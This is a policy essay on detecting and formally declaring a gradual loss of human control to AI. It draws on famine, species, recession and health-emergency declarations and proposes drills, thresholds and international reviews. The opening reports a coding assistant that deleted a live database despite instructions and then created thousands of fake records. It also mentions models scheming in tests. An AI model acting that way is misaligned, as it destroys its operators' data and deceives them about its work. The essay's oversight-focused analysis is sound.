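Documented cases then determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. At Level 3, several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern. At Level 5, people can no longer contain or correct the system. One of the cases is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing, and then created more than 4,000 fake user records.

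Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise that people could gradually lose control *to* AI, but their indicators mostly detect a loss of control *of* AI, in which a system escapes its restrictions. If the models in the invented country that automated its ministries always followed instructions, they would remain at Level 0 while deciding 97% of benefit claims. A model that schemed in a laboratory would raise the level to 1 even if nobody outside had ever used it. The paper's working group expected AI to accumulate influence across social and economic life in small steps, but none of the seven indicators measures how much influence it has.

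The framework suits incidents better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies it to the 2026 cases in which models acted against real systems without authorisation, and finds several of the indicators together. Measuring how long operators took to withdraw the model after the alarm could make such cases informative about human influence as well. Withdrawal within an hour would show that the operators were still in charge, while a six-month delay because a hospital could not work without the model would be evidence of dependence.

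### Three figures from 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). The figures come from the Census Bureau, which kept its question unchanged and has no obvious interest in the result. But a firm that uses AI to check spelling counts as much as one that lets AI choose suppliers. Wider use also may not mean deep reliance. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the proportion of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%, even as more large firms expanded their use of AI agents.

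Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This could be an early sign of a loss that is hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they think AI will replace those skills, and an office that hires no juniors today will lack experienced staff in fifteen years. However, the title of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and higher interest rates or earlier overhiring by technology companies could explain some of the gap. Young people may also find jobs elsewhere with employers who need them just as much.

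Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to a measure of delegation. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If this is accurate, it shows how quickly an organisation can hand over skilled work. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a company may want to look advanced to investors or alarming to regulators. An AI can also lead a task without doing it well enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tackled the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

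These figures measure adoption, hiring and delegation, and all three could rise or fall without any change in who controls the outcome. Anthropic's managers may have as much say over its research as before, or they may be approving plans they no longer understand, and someone would have to test the managers to find out which.

### Telling help from replacement

Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. Counting delegated tasks cannot answer this question because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

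Loss of skill doesn't settle whether people have been disempowered either. *Who's in Charge?* does not consider people less empowered when they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A blind woman who uses AI to read her letters would be worse off without it than most users would be, yet it lets her manage her own affairs. An auditor who checked only how well people coped without AI would count her among the most disempowered.

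A better measure is whether outcomes change when people want them to. Suppose two towns let AI write 90% of their planning decisions, and both councils vote to protect old trees. In one town, the refusal rate for applications to fell such trees rises from 10% to 60% within six months. In the other it stays at 10%, because the supplier's model follows its own defaults and nobody at the town hall knows how to change them. The two towns use AI equally, but it carries out the council's wishes only in the first. An auditor could run the same test in many countries by tracking what happens after ordinary rule changes. The test covers only changes people think to ask for, however, and if AI had shaped what the councillors wanted, both towns might pass.

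Loss of control is even harder to measure when AI helps each person but weakens the group. Suppose AI lets 1,000 translators each do twice as much work. If demand grows by half, clients need only 750 translators. Each of the 750 is more capable than before, but a strike would be less of a threat, especially if clients could make do with AI alone. If demand triples instead, clients need 1,500 translators, and the profession could gain influence. A study of individual translators would show that AI had helped them in both cases.

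Auditors could measure institutions as well as people. In a benefits office, for example, they could plant errors to see whether staff caught them, change a rule and check that decisions changed accordingly, and have staff handle a week's claims without AI. They could also estimate how many employees would have to refuse an order before the office could not carry it out. No single test would be decisive, and governments would have to let the auditors in. But an office that did badly on all of them would have lost influence in a way that income figures and AI adoption rates could not show. The first round would be especially valuable, because once experienced staff have left, nobody can measure what they were able to do.

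## When to declare a problem that has no event

A government can ignore an auditor's measurement showing that a benefits office misses most planted errors. A declaration is a formal finding by an authorised body that something has crossed a stated threshold, with stated consequences. It gives the problem a date, so a legislator can ask what the government has done since. A named body has to make the finding or decline to, and governments agree on the consequences before they know whose office will fail.

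Experts in several fields already decide when to declare problems that develop gradually. Hunger, the decline of a species and a recession have no obvious first day, and an epidemic has usually been spreading for a while before a laboratory identifies it.

### Famine

UN agencies, governments and charities grade hunger on a shared five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). As FEWS NET (2024), an American-funded early-warning network, explains, an area is in famine when three things are true:

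- At least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

In a city of a million people, the last condition means 200 deaths a day.

FEWS NET and other monitors do not announce a famine until the independent experts of the Famine Review Committee have reviewed the evidence. According to UN News (2024), all the partners in the analysis must agree on the conclusion, which the committee verifies. The finding does not oblige anyone to send food. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* notes that the finding still carries legal and political weight, because it can be a war crime to starve civilians.

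### The Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates species by their risk of extinction on its Red List. One criterion is how far a population has fallen over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A species is Vulnerable if the fall is at least 30%, Endangered at 50% and Critically Endangered at 80%. Three generations of elephants take about 75 years, and a 50% fall spread evenly over that time is only 0.9% a year, which an annual count would probably miss.

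These thresholds rise to 50%, 70% and 90% if the causes of the decline have stopped and are reversible and well understood. IUCN therefore already treats a loss as less alarming when recovery is likely.

Specialists assess each species for the IUCN Red List, and other experts review their work. Governments do not vote. A listing does not ban hunting or fishing by itself. Critics mainly object that the criterion based on population decline can raise false alarms for abundant species. When IUCN listed the southern bluefin tuna as Critically Endangered in 1996, some fisheries scientists objected that extinction was not near because so many fish remained.

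### Recessions

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee has no fixed formula, and an extreme result for depth, spread or duration can partly offset a weak result for another of the three. NBER's president appoints the members, so politicians have no formal say.

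The committee waits until it has no doubt. It announced the starts of the six recessions since 1980 between 4 and 12 months late, with an average delay of about 7 months. On 1 December 2008, eleven weeks after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, it announced that a recession had begun the previous December. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were over before it announced that they had started. Because it waits, the committee has not had to change any date it has announced since 1978. The delay does little harm because no tax or benefit depends on the announcement.

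### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He consults the affected country and takes advice from a committee of experts. If the country has not agreed within 48 hours, the process continues anyway.

In 2024 governments added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the conditions. A communicable disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, coordinated action by whole governments and societies. WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before these harms occur, because a high risk of them is enough.

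In May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Director-General decided that the new tier did not apply and declared the lower one. It was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). The committee agreed two days later. Countries then received recommendations according to their risk. Those with cases had to report new ones daily, and every country was to report its progress quarterly, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

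Temporary recommendations like these expire after three months unless WHO renews them. For ongoing risks, the regulations also allow standing recommendations, which don't require an emergency. Even so, WHO declared polio an emergency in 2014 and was still renewing that status more than eleven years later, by which time it was hardly a sign that anything had changed.

### How declarations go wrong

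Declarations often come late, and sometimes the criteria make this unavoidable. One criterion for famine is the death rate, so many people have already died by the time anyone declares one, as UNICEF USA points out. The threshold can also be wrong for the place. In *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (2026), the epidemiologist L.H. Lumey argues that the IPC's death-rate threshold was meant for rural Africa, and that mass starvation in a middle-income city can go unclassified for a long time. If declaring disempowerment required proof that the loss of control was complete, that declaration would also come only after the harm had happened.

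Missing data cause a different kind of delay. UN News' *Sudan* reports that in October 2026, surveys of two camps in Darfur found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished, above the famine threshold, but the Famine Review Committee did not have enough surveys for a full analysis. Aid cuts are making this worse, according to a UN official in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026). The places in most trouble tend to have the poorest data. The same could easily be true of ministries, since one that has lost its experienced staff has also lost the people who could describe what is missing.

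Governments can put pressure on the result. *Five levels of famine prevention* notes that national governments often lead the classification of their own countries, despite having a stake in the outcome. Pressure is hard to prove, because a technical choice made for honest reasons can also change the verdict when a figure is near the threshold. In Ayod County, South Sudan, a 2017 survey first put the death rate at 2.03 per 10,000 a day, just above the famine threshold. According to *Anatomy of a famine*, the final report extended the period covered from 107 to 126 days, which cut the rate to 1.89. If both figures come from the same households, the death rate over the extra 19 days was only about 1.1. If those were the earliest days, including them weakened the evidence that the death rate was rising.

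If nobody has declared a problem, the public may also infer that there isn't one. Nobody declared a famine in Somalia in 2017–18, yet *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* estimates that the food crisis caused about 45,000 extra deaths. A declaring body can discourage this inference by publishing a result for every case and saying which ones it cannot judge. The Red List has a Data Deficient category, and IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) left some South Sudanese areas "unclassified" when it reviewed Pibor County.

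### Setting a tolerance

Banks always face some fraud, so they escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance, not whenever a customer loses money. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach to ongoing harms from AI, in three steps.

Companies and regulators would start by agreeing on categories, because OpenAI's figures on users' mental health and Anthropic's on disempowerment potential overlap but don't measure the same thing. Next, companies would collect data continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Regulators would set tolerances only after that, and a breach could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a figure above a fixed limit. If regulators skip the earlier steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

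An invented government with 30 offices shows how much depends on the type of threshold. Every year its auditors plant 200 errors among the recommendations that an AI system makes to each office, and record the share that staff catch. They are considering three alarms:

| Office | Share of errors caught | Level alarm: below 60% | One-year alarm: down 5 points or more | Long-run alarm: 15 points or more below the first audit |
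|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Starts at 90% and falls by 2 points a year | Year 16 | Only by chance | Year 8 |
| Weather | Always 55%, because the models have long been better than the staff | Every year (false) | Only by chance | Never |
| Tax | Drops from 88% to 78% in a reorganisation, then recovers | Never | Once (false) | Never |

The one-year alarm also goes off by chance. If staff catch 80% of errors, a score from 200 planted errors has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, and the difference between two years' scores has one of about 4 points. An unchanged office would therefore show a fall of 5 points or more in about 11% of years, and 30 such offices would produce about three false alarms a year. The declining benefits office would set off the alarm in roughly 23% of years, and officials could easily mistake those alarms for bad luck. Raising the limit to 10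 points would reduce false alarms to about one every five years across the 30 offices, but the alarm would hardly ever detect the benefits office's decline.

The long-run alarm does best here because a slow decline becomes larger than the noise over a long enough period. The Red List measures decline over three generations for the same reason. But the long-run alarm also produces false alarms. For example, it would go off because surveyors no longer draw maps by hand, although few people would want that skill back.

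### Testing whether people could take the work back

Level and rate thresholds both require agreement on how much automation is too much, and no such agreement exists. Under a reversibility threshold, auditors would instead check whether people could take a function back within a stated time and at a stated cost. A government could then automate as much as it liked, provided that people could still take each function back within those limits.

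Suppose AI decides 99% of a country's 2 million benefit claims a year, and the limit for returning those decisions to people is twelve months. A caseworker can decide 1,000 claims a year, so the country would need 2,000 caseworkers to handle them all. If each experienced caseworker can train three recruits in six months, and the recruits can then train others, the workforce quadruples every six months. At the same level of automation, a ministry with 500 experienced caseworkers would need six months to recover, and one with 20 would need two years.

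To stay within twelve months, the ministry must keep at least 125 experienced caseworkers (125 × 4 × 4 = 2,000). At $50,000 each, they would cost $6.25 million a year, compared with $100 million for a full staff. This estimate is optimistic, since new recruits seldom make good teachers. Even so, keeping the ability to reverse the automation could cost much less than not automating.

Public health offers a loose precedent for basing a declaration on what people can still do. After the West African Ebola epidemic, *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argued that a country's need for outside help should be a primary condition for declaring an emergency, because waiting for case numbers to grow risks missing threats in their early stages.

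A drill could check what the ministry says. Auditors would choose a region at random and, at short notice, have its staff decide a month's claims without AI. The AI would decide the same claims in the background so that no payments were late. If the region received 2,000 claims and staff decided 500 of them correctly, it would have a quarter of the capacity it needed. The auditors would also watch experienced staff train a few recruits, because the recovery time depends on how fast recruits learn. A failed drill would give a specific date to a loss of control that is otherwise too gradual to have one.

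Some objections to this test are practical. A ministry could keep a small team just to pass the audit, although choosing the region at random makes that harder. In a hospital, working without AI might harm patients, so doctors would have to practise on old cases or simulations. Offices might also pass when tested one at a time even if the country could not take back all their work at once. If 40 offices each needed 2,000 recruits, they would be competing to hire 80,000 people in total.

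There are also limits to what the test can show. People have never done some of the work that automated systems do, such as checking thousands of card payments a second for fraud. In those cases, auditors could only test whether people could change the rules, switch suppliers or do without the service. It is also hard to imagine a drill for taking back influence over culture. Most seriously, a country might pass every drill for thirty years and never take anything back, because doing so would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that had also automated. Reversibility is still the best of the three thresholds for public services, because a country that had lost the ability to reverse course could not take a service back even if it wanted to.

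### Who should declare, and by what majority

A single official can act fast, as WHO's Director-General did in 2026, but governments can pressure one person more easily than a group. A vote by governments would be worse, because many of them would be judging their own practices. A panel of independent experts, working from audits done by others, seems the best choice. The government under review should be able to comment on the evidence but not vote.

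The majority matters a great deal. Suppose a panel has 15 members, an office really has crossed the threshold, and each member independently has an 80% chance of recognising it. If the office is sound, each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking that it has crossed:

| Votes needed | Real crossing declared | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 94% | 0.01% |
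| 15 (unanimity) | 3.5% | Practically none |

Members of a real panel would read the same reports and perhaps use the same AI tools, so they would often be wrong together, and false alarms would be more common than this. This is a reason to prefer a two-thirds majority to a simple one. Unanimity would let one nervous or partisan member block a finding. Committees that work by consensus do talk until they agree, but this may delay the finding or weaken its wording.

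Governments will probably want some power to overrule the panel. A finding could stand unless they reject it by a two-thirds vote within 60 days. The World Trade Organization's rule is stricter. A panel's ruling takes effect unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

The panel should vote on every office on a fixed date each year and choose between "crossed", "not crossed" and "not enough evidence". Two consecutive verdicts of "not enough evidence" could count as a crossing if the government had refused access, so that governments don't benefit from withholding data. A poor country whose records were simply bad should get help collecting them instead.

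The panel should also publish its votes and reasons. *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes recurring criticism of how WHO's emergency committees choose members, deliberate and apply their criteria. Researchers could then use the public record to grade the panel's timing. *Early Warning Systems and Emergency Declarations During Brazil's Largest Dengue Outbreak* grades Brazilian officials' timing by whether they declared an emergency before, during or after the week risk reached epidemic level, or not at all.

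### What should follow automatically

Heavier consequences make a declaration more useful, but they also give governments more reason to fight it and make false alarms more harmful. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to American households automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low over the previous 12 months. The rate crossed that threshold in the summer of 2024, but NBER has not dated a recession to that year.

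The automatic consequences of a failed drill should therefore do little harm if the panel is wrong. The government could have 90 days to publish a recovery plan with a budget. Until the office passed another drill, the ministry could not dismiss its remaining experienced staff, and the state could not close the courses that train their successors. If the finding were wrong, the country would have paid some unnecessary salaries. Switching off the AI should not be automatic, because an office that has just failed its drill is the least able to work without it. Parliament could decide separately whether to limit further automation.

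WHO's three-month expiry makes sense for an outbreak, which may be over by then, but a ministry could wait out a deadline without training anybody. A declaration about a gradual loss of human control should end only when the office passes a drill. Until then, the panel should publish the office's estimated recovery time every year so that legislators can see whether it is getting shorter.

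## Redesigning emergency bodies for slow monitoring and scheduled review

Somebody would have to employ such a panel, run the drills and receive the findings. Governments that already have an emergency body for AI could arrange this in three ways:

- **Widened mandate:** the body's crisis staff also watch for a slow loss of control, and its rules make this something to report.
- **Attached review:** the crisis staff keep their present job, but the same agreement adds a review on a fixed date, with a few analysts of its own.
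- **Separate monitor:** a new organisation collects data and publishes findings, and it can ask the emergency body to bring governments together.

| | Widened mandate | Attached review | Separate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Lowest | Low: a few analysts and a yearly meeting | Highest: its own staff, offices and data agreements |
| **Independence** | Weak, since crisis staff take orders from governments | Moderate, if the analysts can publish without permission | Potentially strong |
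| **Political feasibility** | Good | Fair | Poor at present |
| **Risk of dilution** | High | Moderate | Low |

These ratings are rough judgements, and independence depends heavily on who pays. A separate monitor that one large government could bankrupt by withdrawing its funding would be less independent than a team of three analysts with a guaranteed ten-year budget.

The widened mandate would cost little but is probably the worst choice. A duty officer who handles break-ins has no training in labour statistics, and her managers will judge her by how fast she responds to calls. An attached review looks best for the next few years, because governments could agree to it without founding a new organisation. Its main weakness is that governments could also quietly let it lapse.

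### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the early 1980s, the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner promoted centres to help prevent a nuclear crisis, possibly with American and Soviet officers working side by side. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to a more modest version, in which each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital. A dedicated link between the centres began working in 1988. The centres sent standard notices, at first mainly about missile launches, while leaders kept the hotline for crises.

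The centres then took on much more work under arms control treaties. That December the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and they exchanged its data and notices through the centres, as they did under later treaties. Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day, including routine ones about moving a missile from one base to another. In 2013 the governments also agreed to use the link for warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

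So a channel that grew out of fear of a crisis can carry routine information for decades, and the daily traffic keeps its staff in practice. But the centres only passed on data that treaties had defined, and their officers did not have to judge whether the nuclear balance was becoming dangerous. An AI channel could easily forward each country's yearly figures on human caseworkers, but other people would have to interpret them.

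The traffic also depended on the treaties. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending most of the notices, the United States stopped sending its own that June, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The centres still serve a much smaller purpose, because launch notices come under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia used the link shortly before it fired a new missile at Ukraine in November 2024.

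### What reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. It required governments to review it after five years, and they have held another review roughly every five years since.

Governments used these conferences to add some of what the treaty lacked, and they did not need a biological attack to prompt them. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added more topics. In 2006 they created a permanent support office, initially with three staff.

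The Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences never led to inspections. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme. That year's conference was suspended and ended a year later without a scheme. Conferences decide by consensus, so a single government can block almost anything. For most of the convention's history, fewer than half of its members submitted their yearly information. The Soviet Union did submit it, but hid an enormous weapons programme that Russia admitted to in 1992.

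A review of gradual disempowerment would probably have similar results if it relied on consensus and on governments' own reports. It might create a reporting form and a small office to collect the responses. Both would be worth having, but some governments would submit false reports or none at all.

### A design for an attached review

The founding agreement should set the review dates, and the review should go ahead even if a government stays away. Talks between rivals rarely work like this. The American and Chinese militaries have had an agreement since 1998 to consult on safety at sea. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that at their annual meeting in November they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, then agreed on topics for 2027. A yearly AI review could follow a similar agenda.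 But China cancelled the military meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The founding agreement cannot force a government to attend, but it can authorise the analysts to publish that year's report from public sources and mark which answers are missing.

Each government would also answer a standing data request every year without waiting for anyone to ask. For ten essential services, such as benefits, tax and hospital records, it might cover four questions:

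- How long would people need to take the service back from AI?
- How many experienced staff could do the work, and how many could teach it?
- When did staff last run the service without AI, and what happened?
- Which supplier could the service not replace within six months?

The analysts could add better questions later, but they should keep the old ones, since a new question has no earlier answers to compare with.

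A table-top exercise could help officials understand what the answers mean. It would cover ten years in a day, with a half-hour round for each year, whereas most such exercises cover a single crisis in an afternoon. In each round, players would receive a budget, some reasonable proposals for automation and the latest figures. Nothing would go wrong until round eight, when the main supplier would raise its price fivefold and the players would find out whether they could refuse to pay. Half the teams would see each year's figures next to the previous year's, and the other half would see them next to those from round one. If the second group objected several rounds earlier, that would be a good reason to print a fixed baseline in every real report.

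Governments should have to answer the findings of each AI review. The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created after the financial crisis, offers a model. A government that receives one of its recommendations must act on it or explain why it has not. In 2016 the Board publicly warned eight countries about risks building up in their housing markets, and in 2019 it sent six of them recommendations. None of these countries was in a housing crisis at the time. The AI reviewers could give governments six months to answer, then publish each answer or report that none had arrived.

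The agreement should also set out how a finding leads to a decision. If an office had crossed the declaration threshold and its government's answer was inadequate, ministers would have to discuss it within 90 days. They would choose from measures they had already accepted in principle, such as paying for training or pausing further automation of that service. A qualified majority could be enough, as it is for adjusting the ozone limits. The emergency body would contribute its contacts and its secure line. If the review found that nine countries' hospitals relied on one supplier, the crisis staff would also get the file so they could prepare for that supplier's failure.

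### Which clock the review should follow

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both found that AI task horizons were doubling about every four months. A task horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that pace, a model that could handle two-hour tasks would have successors that handled 16-hour tasks after one year and 8,192-hour tasks after four, which is nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

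This is a calculation rather than a forecast. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were five months, horizons would grow about 780-fold in four years instead of 4,096-fold. At either rate, a report every four years would mostly describe models that hardly anyone still used.

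Firms adopt AI far more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that share kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would double about every 28 months, or fewer than two times in a four-year review cycle. Reviewing every four years therefore looks reasonable if adoption is the only measure.

Neither rate measures how fast people are losing the ability to take work back, which the review needs to detect. Suppose a benefits ministry has 500 experienced caseworkers and needs at least 125 to take its work back within a year. If a quarter of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, 500 × 0.75ᵗ will remain after t years, which falls below 125 after about 4.8 years. A review every four years would find 158 caseworkers in year four, which is still enough, and 50 in year eight, more than three years after the number fell below 125. A yearly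 review would find the shortage in year five.

Even year five is too late to prevent the shortage, since a government needs time to respond. Suppose it takes six months to answer a finding and another year to train new caseworkers. With yearly reviews, up to 2.5 years could pass between the day staffing falls below a warning level and the day it recovers. To stay above 125 caseworkers throughout, the ministry would need a warning level of 125 / 0.75²·⁵, or about 257. With reviews every four years, the delay could be 5.5 years and the warning level would have to be about 608, more caseworkers than the ministry employed at the start.

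The basic review should therefore happen every year. A longer report every four years could examine culture and politics, where one year's change is hard to distinguish from noise. Task horizons are still useful for deciding which services to examine next. But an organisation can hand over skilled work to AI between two annual reviews, as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests, so ministries should have to give notice before they automate most of a service. The analysts could then examine it early.

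### Whether the US–China dialogue could carry a review

The US–China arrangement already combines a dialogue with an incident channel, so it has the basic structure of an attached review. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, and that officials were preparing the next session, on 27 November, through the same mechanism. That date comes from one newspaper, and no public account of what the session covered is available yet.

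Trade officials are a reasonable choice for a slow problem, because they deal with jobs and industries more than cyber specialists do. Their mechanism can also lead to actual meetings. The two countries agreed on a farm-trade working group in the same September round, and it had met in Beijing by 25 November, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026).

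The disadvantage is that a trade dispute could end the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

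The agenda could expand. According to ChinaTechNews, Bessent said in his November speech that the need to deal with new areas of risk would increase as AI advanced. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that China's public summary did not list the areas of work he had named, and that no public document specified who would staff the channel.

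Politics sets a tighter limit, and a joint US-Chinese panel with the power to make findings against either country looks out of reach. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

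Under a yearly agenda item, the United States and China could each describe how they would keep essential services running without AI, and compare methods. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Their understanding on military AI would be a good early topic, since TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Each side could report every year what it counts as human involvement.

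Some Chinese experts already have similar ideas. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends "sustained monitoring and early adjustment" for effects that accumulate over time, which it reports in employment and education. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The report does not represent any government, but American and Chinese officials could discuss its categories without either side having to propose them.

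Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in the title of their post that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A yearly agenda item on slow changes could help form that habit by giving the two governments something to discuss even in a year without incidents.

### Objections

The most practical objection is mission creep, the worry that extra duties will make an emergency body worse at handling emergencies. WHO's experience supports this. Its work ranges from setting air-quality guidelines to fighting epidemics, and for 2014–15 it cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half. When Ebola then spread through West Africa, WHO responded slowly. In 2016 it set up a single emergencies programme with its own budget and workforce.

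That reform is an argument against the widened mandate, but it fits an attached review quite well if the hotline and the review have separate staff and money. The two should also use clearly different kinds of message, so that a duty officer can tell a warning from an annual staffing return without opening it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could misread a technical event as an attack.

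Another objection is that rivals will not share such data, which is mostly right for the United States and China. A list of services that a country cannot run without AI is also a list of targets. Enemies exchanged sensitive figures under the nuclear treaties because each feared the other's missiles, but a government might be pleased to learn that its rival's tax office could no longer work without AI. Paul Triolo told VOA that even the incident channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

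Rivals could still exchange methods, and countries that buy from the same suppliers have better reasons to exchange results. Countries could give the analysts exact answers and publish only ranges, such as a recovery time of 6 to 12 months. Given the Soviet example, the analysts should also watch some drills in person. Many countries may simply not have the data. AI incidents and near misses are easier to record than a slow loss of skill, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

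A critic could object that a review changes nothing if the body conducting it cannot enforce its findings. Several countries tightened their mortgage rules in the years after the European Systemic Risk Board warned them, but their own regulators had also been worried, so the Board may not deserve much credit. A review is unlikely to stop a government from automating something that saves it billions. It has a better chance when the remedy is cheap, such as keeping a small core of experienced caseworkers, and the ministry has never thought about it.

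National measures matter more than an international review. Only a national or local government can keep those caseworkers, pay for their successors' courses and run a drill, and none of this requires China's consent. An international review mainly helps with what a country cannot do alone. It can make results comparable and show a government thinking of slowing automation in its army or industry whether its competitors are slowing down too. A government that wants such a review could begin with drills in its own ministries, publish the results, and ask its neighbours for theirs.
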